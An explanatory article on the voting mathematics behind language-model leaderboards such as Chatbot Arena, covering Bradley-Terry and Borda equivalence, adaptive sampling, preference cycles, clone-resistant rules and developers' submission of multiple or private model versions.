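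Suppose the head-to-head rates of the five-voter example stay the same, but A and C meet k times as often as the other pairs. A wins five battles against B and 2k against C, for a total of 5 + 2k. C wins three against B and 3k against A, for a total of 3 + 3k. A and C still face the same opposition, since each meets B five times and they meet each other 5k times. Steps 2 to 4 of the proof therefore still apply to A and C, with 5k imaginary battles instead of five, so the one with more wins gets the higher score.

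| k | A's wins | C's wins | Bradley-Terry leader | Predicted rate for A against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | A by 53 points | 57.6% |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | Tie | 50.0% |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | C by 21 points | 47.0% |
| 10 | 25 | 33 | C by 54 points | 42.2% |

Voters' preferences are the same throughout the table, but the totals are equal when k is 2 and C wins for every larger k. As k grows, C's lead approaches 70 points, the lead it would have if only the votes between A and C counted.

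The winner changes because the fit can't match all three win rates at once, and the schedule determines how large the error is for each pair. For each model, the errors must sum to zero when weighted by the number of battles in each pair. At k = 1, the prediction for A is 17.6 points too low against B and 17.6 points too high against C. At k = 3, it is 21 points too low against B and 7 points too high against C. A and C now meet three times as often as A and B, so an error against C one third as large balances the error against B. The fit therefore has to be more accurate for pairs that meet more often.

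If the votes followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, there would be no errors to distribute, and every schedule that connects the models would lead to the same strengths, given enough votes. So unless the formula is wrong, an uneven schedule can change the winner only by chance.

Copeland's rule gives the same result for every k because it depends only on which model won each pairing. Borda does too, as long as the operator averages the head-to-head rates. A plain win percentage over all battles can rank the models differently as k changes. At k = 1, A has won 70% of its battles and C 60%, but at k = 3, A has won 55% and C is still at 60%.

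When a schedule is uneven for other models as well, even Bradley-Terry can rank models in a different order from their win totals. A model that often meets weak opponents wins more battles, but the formula also predicts more wins for it, so it gains only if it wins more than predicted. This correction for opponent strength is the main reason to fit a statistical model when the schedule is uneven.

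### Adaptive sampling and Arena's correction

Operators have a good reason to let some pairs meet more often, because a few votes can show that a strong model beats a weak one, but two nearly equal models need many more. LMSYS reported in 2024 that it concentrated votes on pairs with similar performance, where the results were most uncertain. This made k larger for the pairs that matter most at the top.

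LMSYS then developed a more systematic rule, known as adaptive sampling. For each pair, it estimates how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval around that pair's win rate. The chance of showing the pair is proportional to this reduction. If V is the estimated variance of a pair's result and n the number of votes it already has, the reduction is proportional to:

√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

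If two pairs have equal variances, one with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to appear next as one with 1,000. A pair with a larger variance is also more likely to appear than another with the same number of votes. LMSYS found that the rule reduced the number of votes needed for a given precision, sometimes by a lot.

Adaptive sampling alone would let the operator's schedule influence the winner. LMSYS prevented this by dividing each vote's contribution to the log-likelihood by the probability of sampling its pair. At k = 3, A against C makes up three-fifths of the battles, and each of the other pairs makes up one-fifth. A vote between A and C therefore gets a weight of 5/3, and every other vote a weight of 5. The weighted totals are:

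- For A: 5 wins over B × 5, plus 6 wins over C × 5/3, which makes 35
- For C: 3 wins over B × 5, plus 9 wins over A × 5/3, which makes 30

The ratio of 35 to 30 equals the original 7 to 6, and A leads by 53 points again. These weights give every pair the same total, so the proof applies and the ranking returns to the Borda order.

This correction targets a schedule in which every pair is equally likely. LMSYS chose that target, and the uncorrected scores at k = 3 are biased relative to it. An operator who cares mainly about comparisons between leading models could instead target a schedule that gives those pairs three times the weight, and C would then win. Nobody can tell from the votes which target is right. By weighting pairs equally, Arena has in effect chosen to pick the winner by average win rate, apart from the adjustments for style and other biases.

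Arena still uses the version of the weighting it introduced in July 2025. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company has logged all changes to its ranking method since that month, and the log shows no withdrawal of the weighting up to 26 October 2026. The company also released the code behind all its leaderboards in LMArena's *arena rank*, which lists reweighting for models with fewer battles as a feature.

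Under Arena's written policy, sampling is now closer to even than it was in 2024. The policy still allows adjustments, but its latest version no longer mentions extra battles for new and leading models. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 critique of the site, reported unequal sampling rates between developers.

Weights can correct an uneven schedule only if every pair has met at least a few times. Suppose A and B had never met in the five-voter example. The only votes left would be C's 3-to-2 wins over each of them, and Bradley-Terry would put C about 70 points above A and B, which would tie. Removing the votes between A and B thus changes the Bradley-Terry winner from the Borda winner to C, the Condorcet winner.

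Arena's schedule has such gaps because retired models can't meet new ones, and because the policy requires at least one public model in every battle, so two models in private testing never meet. For these pairs, the Bradley-Terry fit estimates a result from the opponents the two models share. This estimate is sound if the formula is right, but if it is wrong, the ranking may differ from the one that average win rates would give under a complete schedule.

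The average can also include battles against models that no longer appear on the leaderboard. Arena explained in August 2025 that it uses these battles in its calculation because they still provide information about the listed models. Including them reduces the uncertainty of the scores, but it also means that a listed model's rank may depend partly on how well it did against models that nobody can choose any more.

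### Other ways to fit the same formula

The equivalence with Borda comes from the likelihood fit, not from the Bradley-Terry formula itself. Fang and colleagues review other ways to estimate the scores, including Bayesian and spectral methods. A Bayesian fit starts from a prior, an assumption about which scores are plausible before any votes. If the prior is the same bell curve for every model, the most probable scores are those of a likelihood fit with a penalty on large scores, so they keep the Borda order on a balanced schedule. A prior that favours some models over others can change the order.

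Spectral methods instead score each model by the share of time that a random walk among the models spends on it in the long run. At each step, we pick one of the other models at random, then pick a random vote between that model and the current one. If the other model won that vote, the walk moves to it. Otherwise, the walk stays at the current model.

When the votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, these shares are proportional to the strengths, so spectral and likelihood fits approach the same answer as votes accumulate. When the votes don't follow the formula, the two fits can disagree. In the five-voter example, the shares for A, C and B are in the ratio 13 to 12 to 3. A still comes first, but its lead on the Elo scale shrinks from 53 points to 14.

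A slightly different set of voters reverses the order. Suppose eight voters judge every pair of models. Three rank the models A, B, C, and five rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 8 to 0, and C beats both A and B by 5 to 3. A has 11 wins in total, C has 10 and B has 3, so the Borda count and the Bradley-Terry likelihood fit both put A first.

For the spectral fit, the counter must arrive at each model as often as it leaves. For B and A, that gives:

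- B's share × 13 = C's share × 3
- A's share × 5 = B's share × 8 + C's share × 3

The shares for C, A and B are therefore in the ratio 65 to 63 to 15, so C comes first. The method of estimation has changed the winner, even though the schedule is balanced and the formula is the same. The counter is on A much more often than on B, so C's five votes over A count for more than they would in a simple total. But a spectral fit does not always pick the Condorcet winner, since it puts A first in the five-voter example.

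Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, find that Bradley-Terry and Borda can rank the models differently once win rates depart from the formula by an amount on the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of models. A larger field therefore needs a smaller departure. This finding is compatible with the theorem, under which no departure is ever enough on a balanced schedule, because Makur and Singh base their analysis on the long-run shares of a spectral fit, while the theorem concerns maximum likelihood.

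Changing the formula also removes the guarantee. The Thurstone-Mosteller model, an older alternative to Bradley-Terry, replaces σ with the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The win totals then no longer contain all the information about strength, so the proof fails at its first step. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two methods usually give very similar results in practice. But when two AI models have almost the same average win rate, the choice of curve could decide which comes first.

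## What if every model loses to some other model?

Votes can form a *cycle*, in which every model loses to some other model by a majority, so no Condorcet winner exists. In a new example, 20 voters rank three models, A, B and C, which are different from those in the five-voter example.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C |
| 6 | C, A, B |
| 5 | B, C, A |
| 3 | B, A, C |

If each voter judges every pair once, the 60 votes come out like this:

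| Pair | Votes | Head-to-head rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 12 to 8 | A wins 60% | A by 20 points |
| B against C | 14 to 6 | B wins 70% | B by 40 points |
| C against A | 11 to 9 | C wins 55% | C by 10 points |

Each voter's preferences are consistent, but the majorities form a cycle because each is made up of a different set of voters. Twelve voters prefer A to B and 14 prefer B to C, but only six hold both preferences.

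Copeland's rule can't separate the models, since each beats one rival and scores 1. Borda adds up the head-to-head rates:

- A: 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05
- B: 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10
- C: 0.30 + 0.55 = 0.85

B therefore wins under Borda, and also under Bradley-Terry on this balanced schedule. The Bradley-Terry fit puts B about 12 points above A on the Elo scale and 58 above C. It predicts that B beats A 51.7% of the time, but A won 60% of the votes between them. The predictions for the other two pairs are also off by 11.7 percentage points.

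Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no pair ties, no scoring formula can match every majority preference if those preferences form a cycle. They also show that any cycle of more than three models includes three that form a cycle of their own.

### Ranked pairs and Kemeny-Young

Whichever model a leaderboard ranks first here, a majority of voters prefers another one. That majority has 14 voters if C wins, 12 if B wins and 11 if A wins. Some rules select the result that overrules the fewest voters.

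Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987, works through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and keeps each one unless it contradicts those already kept:

1. B beats C by 40 points. Keep this result.
2. A beats B by 20 points. Keep this too, which puts A above B and B above C.
3. C beats A by 10 points. This would complete the cycle, so drop it.

The final order is A, B, C, and A wins.

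Kemeny-Young compares whole rankings instead. For every possible order of the models, it counts the votes that agree with that order.

| Order | Votes that agree | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 + 9 + 14 | 35 |
| B, C, A | 14 + 8 + 11 | 33 |
| B, A, C | 8 + 14 + 9 | 31 |
| C, A, B | 11 + 6 + 12 | 29 |
| A, C, B | 9 + 12 + 6 | 27 |
| C, B, A | 6 + 11 + 8 | 25 |

The order A, B, C has the highest total, so A wins again. In a cycle of three, the two rules always agree, because every order contradicts at least one majority, and contradicting only the smallest overrides the fewest votes. With more models, the rules can disagree, because ranked pairs never contradicts a large majority to keep several smaller ones, while Kemeny-Young does so if that raises the total.

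Kemeny-Young also has a statistical justification. Suppose there is one true order, and each vote independently gets its pair right with the same probability, above one half. The Kemeny-Young order is then the one most likely to have produced the votes. Lanctot and colleagues (2025) trace this result to Condorcet's model of voting and Young's later work. Bradley-Terry assumes instead that voters make fewer mistakes when two models are further apart in quality. That is more realistic if one scale of quality exists, but Bradley-Terry puts B first in this example.

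Kemeny-Young's drawback is the computation it requires. Three models have six possible orders, and ten have 3,628,800. For the 427 models in Text Arena, the number of orders has more than 900 digits. Algorithms can avoid checking every order, but the problem remains hard in the worst case. Ranked pairs requires much less computation because the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of models.

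### The maximal lottery

A *maximal lottery* gives each model a probability, so there doesn't have to be a single winner. The probabilities are set so that no other model or mixture of models beats the lottery on average.

The probabilities come from a game. Two players each secretly name a model, and the player whose model wins the pair collects its margin from the other. Always naming A is a bad plan, since the opponent can answer with C. A safe plan has to break even against each model. If a, b and c are the probabilities of naming A, B and C, this gives three equations:

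- Against A: 10c − 20b = 0, so c = 2b
- Against B: 20a − 40c = 0, so a = 2c
- Against C: 40b − 10a = 0, so a = 4b

The probabilities must add up to 1, so A gets 4/7, B gets 1/7 and C gets 2/7. As a check, a model drawn from this lottery beats B with probability 4/7 × 60% + 1/7 × 50% + 2/7 × 30% = 50%.

B, the Borda winner, has the smallest probability. In a cycle of three, each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, and C beats A by just 10 points. B's large win over C raises A's probability, because it makes C, the only model that beats A, a risky choice.

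A lottery can change abruptly when two models are nearly tied. If C's lead over A shrank almost to zero, the probabilities would approach 2/3 for A and 1/3 for C. If A then pulled ahead of C, it would be the Condorcet winner and get all the probability. On a large leaderboard, a few votes could therefore shift a third of the probability.

Lanctot and colleagues (2023) produce a ranking by removing every model that has a positive probability and solving the game again for the rest. All three models here would share the top level, which would at least show readers that there is a cycle, whereas Bradley-Terry scores 12 points apart would not.

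In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) calculate a separate lottery for each prompt and treat every model with a positive probability as a winner. They add a penalty to the game so that small changes in the votes cause only small changes in the lottery. In simulations with three or five voters, their method identified the winners better than Bradley-Terry did. The two methods did about equally well with one voter, whose preferences contain no cycle.

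Ma and colleagues' test on ten language models, with 8,742 prompts and three judges that each had consistent preferences, gave a less clear result. They measured how badly each method's choice could lose to the best possible opponent. The average worst-case loss was 38.0 points for their method, 39.5 for a Bradley-Terry fit that also adapted to the prompt, and 42.3 for a single maximal lottery covering all prompts. Adapting to the prompt therefore mattered more than allowing for cycles. In direct comparisons, a simpler Bradley-Terry fit that also adapted to the prompt beat their method by 1.4 points.

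### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Lanctot and colleagues (2025) designed Soft Condorcet Optimization as a practical approximation to Kemeny-Young. It gives each model i a rating θ(i) and chooses the ratings that minimise a total loss. A vote for model i over model j adds this amount:

1 / (1 + e^((θ(i) − θ(j))/τ))

The amount is close to 0 if i is rated far above j, exactly 1/2 if their ratings are equal, and close to 1 if i is rated far below j. The setting τ determines how large a gap counts as far. When all the ratings are far apart, the total loss is close to the number of votes that the ranking contradicts. For the 20 voters, the loss is about 25 if the ratings are far apart in the order A, B, C, and 30 if all three ratings are equal.

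Bradley-Terry's loss has no upper limit per vote, so a vote that contradicts a large gap in scores adds far more to the loss than one that contradicts a small gap. In Soft Condorcet Optimization, each vote adds at most 1, which makes the total loss close to a simple count of the votes that contradict the ranking.

This ceiling lies behind the method's main theorem, that a Condorcet winner always gets the top rating. Suppose the Condorcet winner c has won W votes against a rival j and lost V. If p is the loss from each of c's wins, each of its defeats adds 1 − p, and the pair's total is:

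W × p + V × (1 − p) = V + (W − V) × p

W is larger than V, so the total falls whenever p falls, and p falls whenever c's rating rises. This holds against every rival, so the lowest loss requires c to have the highest rating the operator allows.

Another model can still share that rating. In the five-voter example, if the allowed range were only 2τ wide, minimizing the loss would give the top rating to both the Condorcet winner and the model with the most wins. The range of 0 to 100 that Lanctot and colleagues normally used is wide enough to separate them.

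Finding the lowest loss is harder, because the usual method, gradient descent, improves the ratings in small steps and can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Lanctot and colleagues checked how often this matters on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, an archive of data from elections, sports and other sources.

| Candidates | Sets of rankings | Condorcet winner placed first, where one exists |
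|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 423 | 100% |
| 6 to 10 | 442 | 94% to 99% |
| 11 to 500 | 11,282 | 92% to 99% |
| More than 500 | 533 | 56% |

The ranges cover averages for narrower size groups. For 201 to 500 candidates, the group that would include Text Arena, the average was 98%. For the 865 sets with at most ten candidates, Lanctot and colleagues calculated the exact Kemeny-Young order. The two methods disagreed on an average of 0% to 4.3% of pairs, depending on the number of candidates. Another search method guarantees a near-optimal answer in theory, but it can take exponential time and often failed numerically with five or more candidates.

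Lanctot and colleagues also tested how the methods handle missing comparisons. They simulated tournaments of 5 to 200 four-player contests among 20 players with known skills, running each size 200 times. One version drew players at random, and the other favoured matches between players of similar skill. When at least 59% of the pairs had never met, Soft Condorcet Optimization came closest to the true order in both versions. With random draws, it was already the best once 38% were missing. "Elo", again a Bradley-Terry fit, did about as well with random draws but worse when players of similar skill met more often. In the similar-skill version, ranked pairs matched Soft Condorcet Optimization, while Borda and maximal lotteries were among the weakest.

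In these simulations, every player has a single true skill level, so any cycle in the results is noise. The simulations show which methods recover the true ranking from sparse data, but not who should win if voters' preferences really are cyclic.

A third test used human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. The method's ranking got an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players wrong per unseen game, compared with 8.34 for Elo and Copeland. The practical advantage may be smaller, because 8.10 was the method's lowest error during training and the error rose afterward.

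### Inconsistent language-model judges

A single language model acting as judge can produce a cycle by itself. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares every model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model. They used 20 models and two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They showed each judge every pair of answers twice in each order and averaged the results.

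The first test used four groups of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21% to 23% in every group. Much of this inconsistency came from a preference for answers in one position. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the answers reversed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three choices. Position can't explain all of the inconsistency, because GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where the order made no difference.

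Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the position bias but produced more inconsistent preferences. Allowing ties made both problems worse, and a checklist helped only slightly. Both judges date from 2023, so newer ones may have different rates.

Averaging over all the instructions removed most of the inconsistencies. GPT-4-Turbo's averaged votes contained no cycle among the 20 models, though a few cycles appeared when Xu and colleagues showed each pair in one random order instead of both.

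The choice of baseline still affected the ranking. Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, using each one in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. Between any two rankings, an average of 61% of the models kept their rank. A ranking can depend on the baseline even without a cycle. In the five-voter example, one model does best against the weakest rival while another wins the direct comparison.

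Xu and colleagues address this with a round robin, comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. This brought the ranking slightly closer to Chatbot Arena's. After a correction for answer length, the Spearman correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4% and the Kendall correlation from 82.1% to 86.3%. The change in Kendall correlation means that the two rankings disagreed on the order of 13 pairs of models out of 190, down from 17.

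A full round robin also requires many more comparisons. Xu and colleagues propose choosing opponents near a new model's estimated level, so that a model joining a list of 20 needs about five opponents instead of all of them. This gave almost the same results as the full round robin, and neither method relies on a single baseline to decide the ranking.

### Several orderings in one model

A model that chooses inconsistently may be switching between several consistent orderings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this idea on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models repeatedly chose between two items from a list of 50 on four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete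 rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single ordering plus independent noise could explain the choices. This would require strong stochastic transitivity, but in nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were too large for that explanation. The violations remained significant when the wording and option order stayed fixed.

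Their alternative assumes that a model draws one of up to five orderings before each choice and then follows the Bradley-Terry formula for that ordering, with some chance of picking at random instead. The 20 voters produce their cycle in much the same way, from four consistent rankings. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but in one fit, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it third in two of its orderings and 41st in the one it used most.

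The mixture of orderings predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. Its gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and cities. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several orderings, and that no independent evidence confirms the orderings they infer. None of the tasks involved judging AI answers, so mixed orderings are only a plausible explanation for the cycles in AlpacaEval.

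### Cycles in votes between models

Cycles also appear in human votes. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, give an example from Chatbot Arena's votes on tasks with images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. The cycle did not affect first place, because Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat every other model in the comparison. Gharat and colleagues found such cycles often, but every set of language-model preferences they tested had a Condorcet winner.

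An observed cycle can be due to chance. If three models are equally good, each pair's majority is effectively a coin toss, and two of the eight possible combinations are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time, however many votes there are. If the models differ slightly, more votes make chance cycles less likely. *Game Arena* (2026) ranks language models on games including Werewolf, in which players have hidden roles. Its full Werewolf results contain no cycle. Resampled versions of the full data had 0.047 cycles on average, compared with 2.048 for samples of only 1,000 games.

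Cycles are easier to find when the voters are metrics instead of people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, and finds at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects. However, it searched every combination of three metrics from a set of six and counted a subject if any combination produced a cycle. The result shows a risk in combining unlike metrics by majority vote, but it is weak evidence of how often human votes are cyclic.

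The strongest evidence against widespread cycles comes from predicting new votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 AI models from 2023 and 2024 to compare plain Bradley-Terry with more flexible statistical models, including one that gives each AI model several numbers and can represent cycles. Bradley-Terry's prediction error was about 1,050 millinats (thousandths of a unit of log loss) per vote, and the flexible models reduced it by at most 0.2 millinats. On pairs left out of the fitting, the flexible models predicted worse than Bradley-Terry.

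If strong cycles were common, a statistical model that could represent them should have gained more. This test could still miss a small cycle near the top. Suppose one AI model beats another 52% of the time and Bradley-Terry predicts 49%. The error adds about 1.8 millinats of log loss per vote in that pair. If such pairs make up 1% of all votes, the average loss rises by less than 0.02 millinats, which is far too little to notice even though the error could decide which model ranks first.

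### Why theory predicts more cycles

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem under which cycles are almost unavoidable in large sets of answers. At least three people independently rank n answers to the same prompt, without ties. If every ranking is equally likely, the probability of at least one cycle is at least:

1 − c₁ × e^(−c₂n)

Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so the probability approaches 1 as n grows. With three answers, only about 6% of the possible ways to divide opinion among the six rankings produce a cycle.

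The theorem also covers answers of unequal quality. Each answer then has a weight, and a person ranks them by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining answers with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits, however many answers there are.

Unlike this setting, a leaderboard compares models across many prompts, so a model's strengths and weaknesses on individual prompts partly average out. The number of voters also matters. In the version with weights, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another follows the Bradley-Terry formula. If the weights differ, then as more people rank the same answers, the majority preferences come to match the order of the weights and the cycles disappear. In the theorem, however, the number of people stays fixed while the number of answers grows, so more and more answers are nearly equal in quality.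 An established leaderboard with millions of votes is usually closer to the case where the number of people grows, although some of its pairs have few votes.

A single cycle anywhere in the set is enough for the theorem, even if it doesn't include the best answer. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them by 53%, 52% and 51%. They prove that, under the same kind of assumptions, the probability of having any Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of answers, n, grows. With three people, the probability is roughly proportional to 1/√n. But Gharat and colleagues found a Condorcet winner in every data set they tested. Either those sets contained too few models for the effect to show, or real models differ in quality more than the theorem assumes.

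## Can a developer win by entering more versions of its model?

In the five-voter example, two voters rank the models A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. At first the leaderboard lists only A and C, and C wins three of the five votes, which puts it about 70 points ahead under Bradley-Terry. A's developer then enters B, a weaker version of A that every voter ranks just below it. A wins all five votes against B and C wins only three, so A goes from 70 points behind C to 53 points ahead. The developer has taken first place even though no voter has changed their mind about A and C.

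Voting theorists call A and B *clones* because no voter ranks another model between them. Clones don't have to be identical, so an old and a new version of the same model also count if every voter ranks them next to each other.

### Why a weaker version helps

Borda's rule gives every rival equal weight, so each new entry changes what the average measures. If A's developer keeps adding weaker versions, C's win rate stays at 60% while A's rises towards 100%:

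| Weaker versions of A | Votes won by A | Votes won by C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | C |
| 1 | 7 of 10 (70%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | A |
| 2 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 9 of 15 (60%) | A |
| 4 | 22 of 25 (88%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | A |

Bradley-Terry gives the same winners, since its ranking matches the Borda order on a balanced schedule. Arena's reweighting doesn't help, because it gives every model equal weight, however many come from one developer.

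C's developer can respond by entering a weaker version of C. With that model alongside A, B and C, C wins 11 of its 15 votes and A wins nine, so C is first again. The order of A and C now depends on how many extra models each company has entered.

An exact copy of A would not have worked. Voters would split evenly between A and its copy, leaving A with 4.5 votes out of ten and C with six. Exact copies help only against a rival the model already beats. Suppose X beats Y 60% of the time and Z 55% of the time, while Y beats Z 90% of the time. Y leads with an average win rate of 65% to X's 57.5%. Each extra copy of X adds 50 points to the sum of X's win rates but only 40 to the sum of Y's. With two extra copies, X leads 53.75% to 52.5%.

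Clones also distort the predicted win rates between other models. Lanctot and colleagues (2023) give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit to these three rates predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B in the field, Lanctot and colleagues find that Elo predicts only 63%, because the fit now includes many results against B and only one between A and C.

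### Rules that ignore clones

Tideman, who devised ranked pairs, also proposed *independence of clones*, a requirement that rules out this kind of win. Under it, adding a clone may change which member of its group wins, but not whether a member of the group wins or which other candidate wins if none does.

Ranked pairs meets this requirement, apart from complications with tied margins. A clone has the same result and margin as the original against every third model, so each majority it adds duplicates an existing one, and ranked pairs keeps or drops the two together. In the five-voter example, C beats A by 3 to 2, and entering B only adds another 3 to 2 win for C, so C comes first with or without B.

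A maximal lottery meets the requirement too. In the earlier cycle of 20 voters, the probabilities were 4/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 2/7 for C. If C's developer enters an exact copy, C and the copy share the 2/7, and A and B keep their probabilities. If it enters a version that every voter ranks just below C, that version gets probability zero, because naming it in the game is always worse than naming C.

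Lanctot and colleagues list Schulze's method as a third rule with this property, and Borda, Copeland and Kemeny-Young as rules without it. Copeland fails on the same 20 voters, whose rankings gave each model one point. If B's developer adds a version that everyone ranks just below B, A and B rise to two points because each now beats one more model. C stays at one point and loses its share of first place.

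Kemeny-Young agreed with ranked pairs on those voters, putting A first, but clones of C can change its result. Suppose C's developer enters two more versions, and every voter ranks all three versions next to each other. Ignoring the order within the C family, which is the same in both rankings, 81 votes agree with A, B, C and 83 agree with B, C, A, so B now wins. Each extra version of C adds another narrow majority over A, and together these outweigh A's larger majority over B.

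Independence of clones also matters for the earlier argument for ranking A above C. A's supporters treat its unanimous win over B as evidence of quality. That is reasonable if B is an independent competitor, but much less reasonable if A's developer can choose how many models like B to enter.

### Each copy gets its own luck

An extra version can also help when all voters share the same preferences. Every entry collects its own votes, so two identical copies usually get slightly different scores, and the developer benefits from the higher one.

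Hays and colleagues study this effect under conditions that favour Bradley-Terry. Every vote follows the formula exactly, and every pair of models is compared s times. With unlimited votes, the ranking would be correct. The developers want first place, either overall or in a narrower ranking such as open-weight models or models below a certain price, so they also release models that can't win overall.

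In the simplest case, n developers each enter one equally good model, and each has a 1/n chance of coming first. If one developer enters k copies, its chance rises to k/(k + n − 1). With two developers, a second copy raises it from one half to two thirds. Hays and colleagues use this example for Bradley-Terry, but the result holds for any rule that treats all entries alike, including ranked pairs. Independence of clones does not prevent this, because it assumes that every voter ranks the copies next to each other, and separate random votes break that assumption.

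Most models are not equally good, and adding a copy changes the competition for everyone. A strong copy takes wins from the developer's other models as well as from rivals. The main theorem shows when the extra chance of winning outweighs these effects. The model must have at least some fixed probability of winning rankings that matter to its developer, and there must also be a fixed probability that none of the developer's models wins them. Then one more copy raises the developer's expected payoff, provided there are enough models and enough votes per pair that a new competitor causes little disturbance.

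The theorem about luck requires many votes. As votes accumulate, a model that is clearly worse than the leader becomes less likely to win and so stops meeting the first condition. With a great many votes, only nearly tied models still meet it.

The benefit depends on how uncertain each score is. In November 2026, the leader of Text Arena had an interval of ±10 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 5. If identical copies of a model have independent errors of that size, the best of two scores is on average about 3 points too high, and the best of ten about 8. For comparison, the leader was 7 points ahead of the second model.

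Hays and colleagues simulated votes, using Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true qualities. They added between one and five clones of one model at a time and recorded the best rank that any copy reached. In the Coding, Expert and Multi-turn rankings, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair on average, adding a single clone moved some models up about eight places. Many other models had scores close to theirs, so a few points were enough to pass several of them. The gains in Text Arena were much smaller because it had more votes per pair.

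The benefit also nearly disappeared for the very best models, partly because a model that never falls below third place can gain at most two places. But developers care most about those places, so counting ranks gained understates how much a copy might benefit a developer near the top.

### Asking developers to choose in advance

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer submits a ranking of its own models. The operator fits Bradley-Terry scores as usual, then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it.

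Suppose a developer enters two identical copies of a model, which score 1052 and 1069. If it listed the 1052 copy first, the other copy's score drops to 1052. If it listed the 1069 copy first, both scores stay the same. Either way, the developer's best score is that of the copy it listed first. Since it had to choose the order before seeing the votes, entering two copies does no better on average than entering one. The operator doesn't need to know which models are copies for this to work.

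The method guarantees that, for any small amount ε, given enough models and enough votes per pair, a developer can't gain more than ε by doing anything other than entering one copy of each distinct model. If developers rank their models correctly, the largest error in any score also can't increase. In the simulations, clones gained almost nothing on average under this method, though a few models still rose by up to about two places. The overall ranking was often closer to the true order by dozens of swaps between neighbouring models. The method lost this advantage only when the developers' own rankings contained many mistakes.

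Developers might not rank their models honestly. A company with a closed model and a slightly weaker open one may have no chance of winning overall but a good chance among open models. If it ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model also lowers the open one's score, so the company has a reason to reverse the order. Hays and colleagues show that applying the correction separately within each ranking removes this incentive. Another variant applies the correction only between models whose confidence intervals overlap, so a developer's mistaken ranking can't override clear evidence from voters.

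On a live leaderboard, a developer could still get around the method by entering one copy, waiting for its score, and then entering another and ranking it above the first, repeating this until a copy did well. Hays and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

You-Rank-We-Rank also doesn't change the result in the five-voter example. A's developer would honestly rank A above B, so both scores would stand and A would still be ahead of C. The method protects against luck, so an operator that is also worried about the advantage from a weaker clone needs something like ranked pairs as well.

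### The dispute over private versions

Developers can also test versions on Arena before release and publish only the one they like best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using about 2 million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard from January to March 2025. Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, had 43 including its vision models. The paper found no private models from academic laboratories.

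Meta then entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena added the released version to the leaderboard and updated its policies.

In a small experiment, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

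Arena replied, correctly, that the intervals of the identical copies overlapped. The intervals imply that chance would produce a gap of at least 17 points between identical copies about a quarter of the time, so the result is no sign of a fault in the scoring. But it shows that chance alone could move a model four places at that point in the table. Arena's defence has also become weaker since November 2025, when it began ranking models by score alone, even when their intervals overlap.

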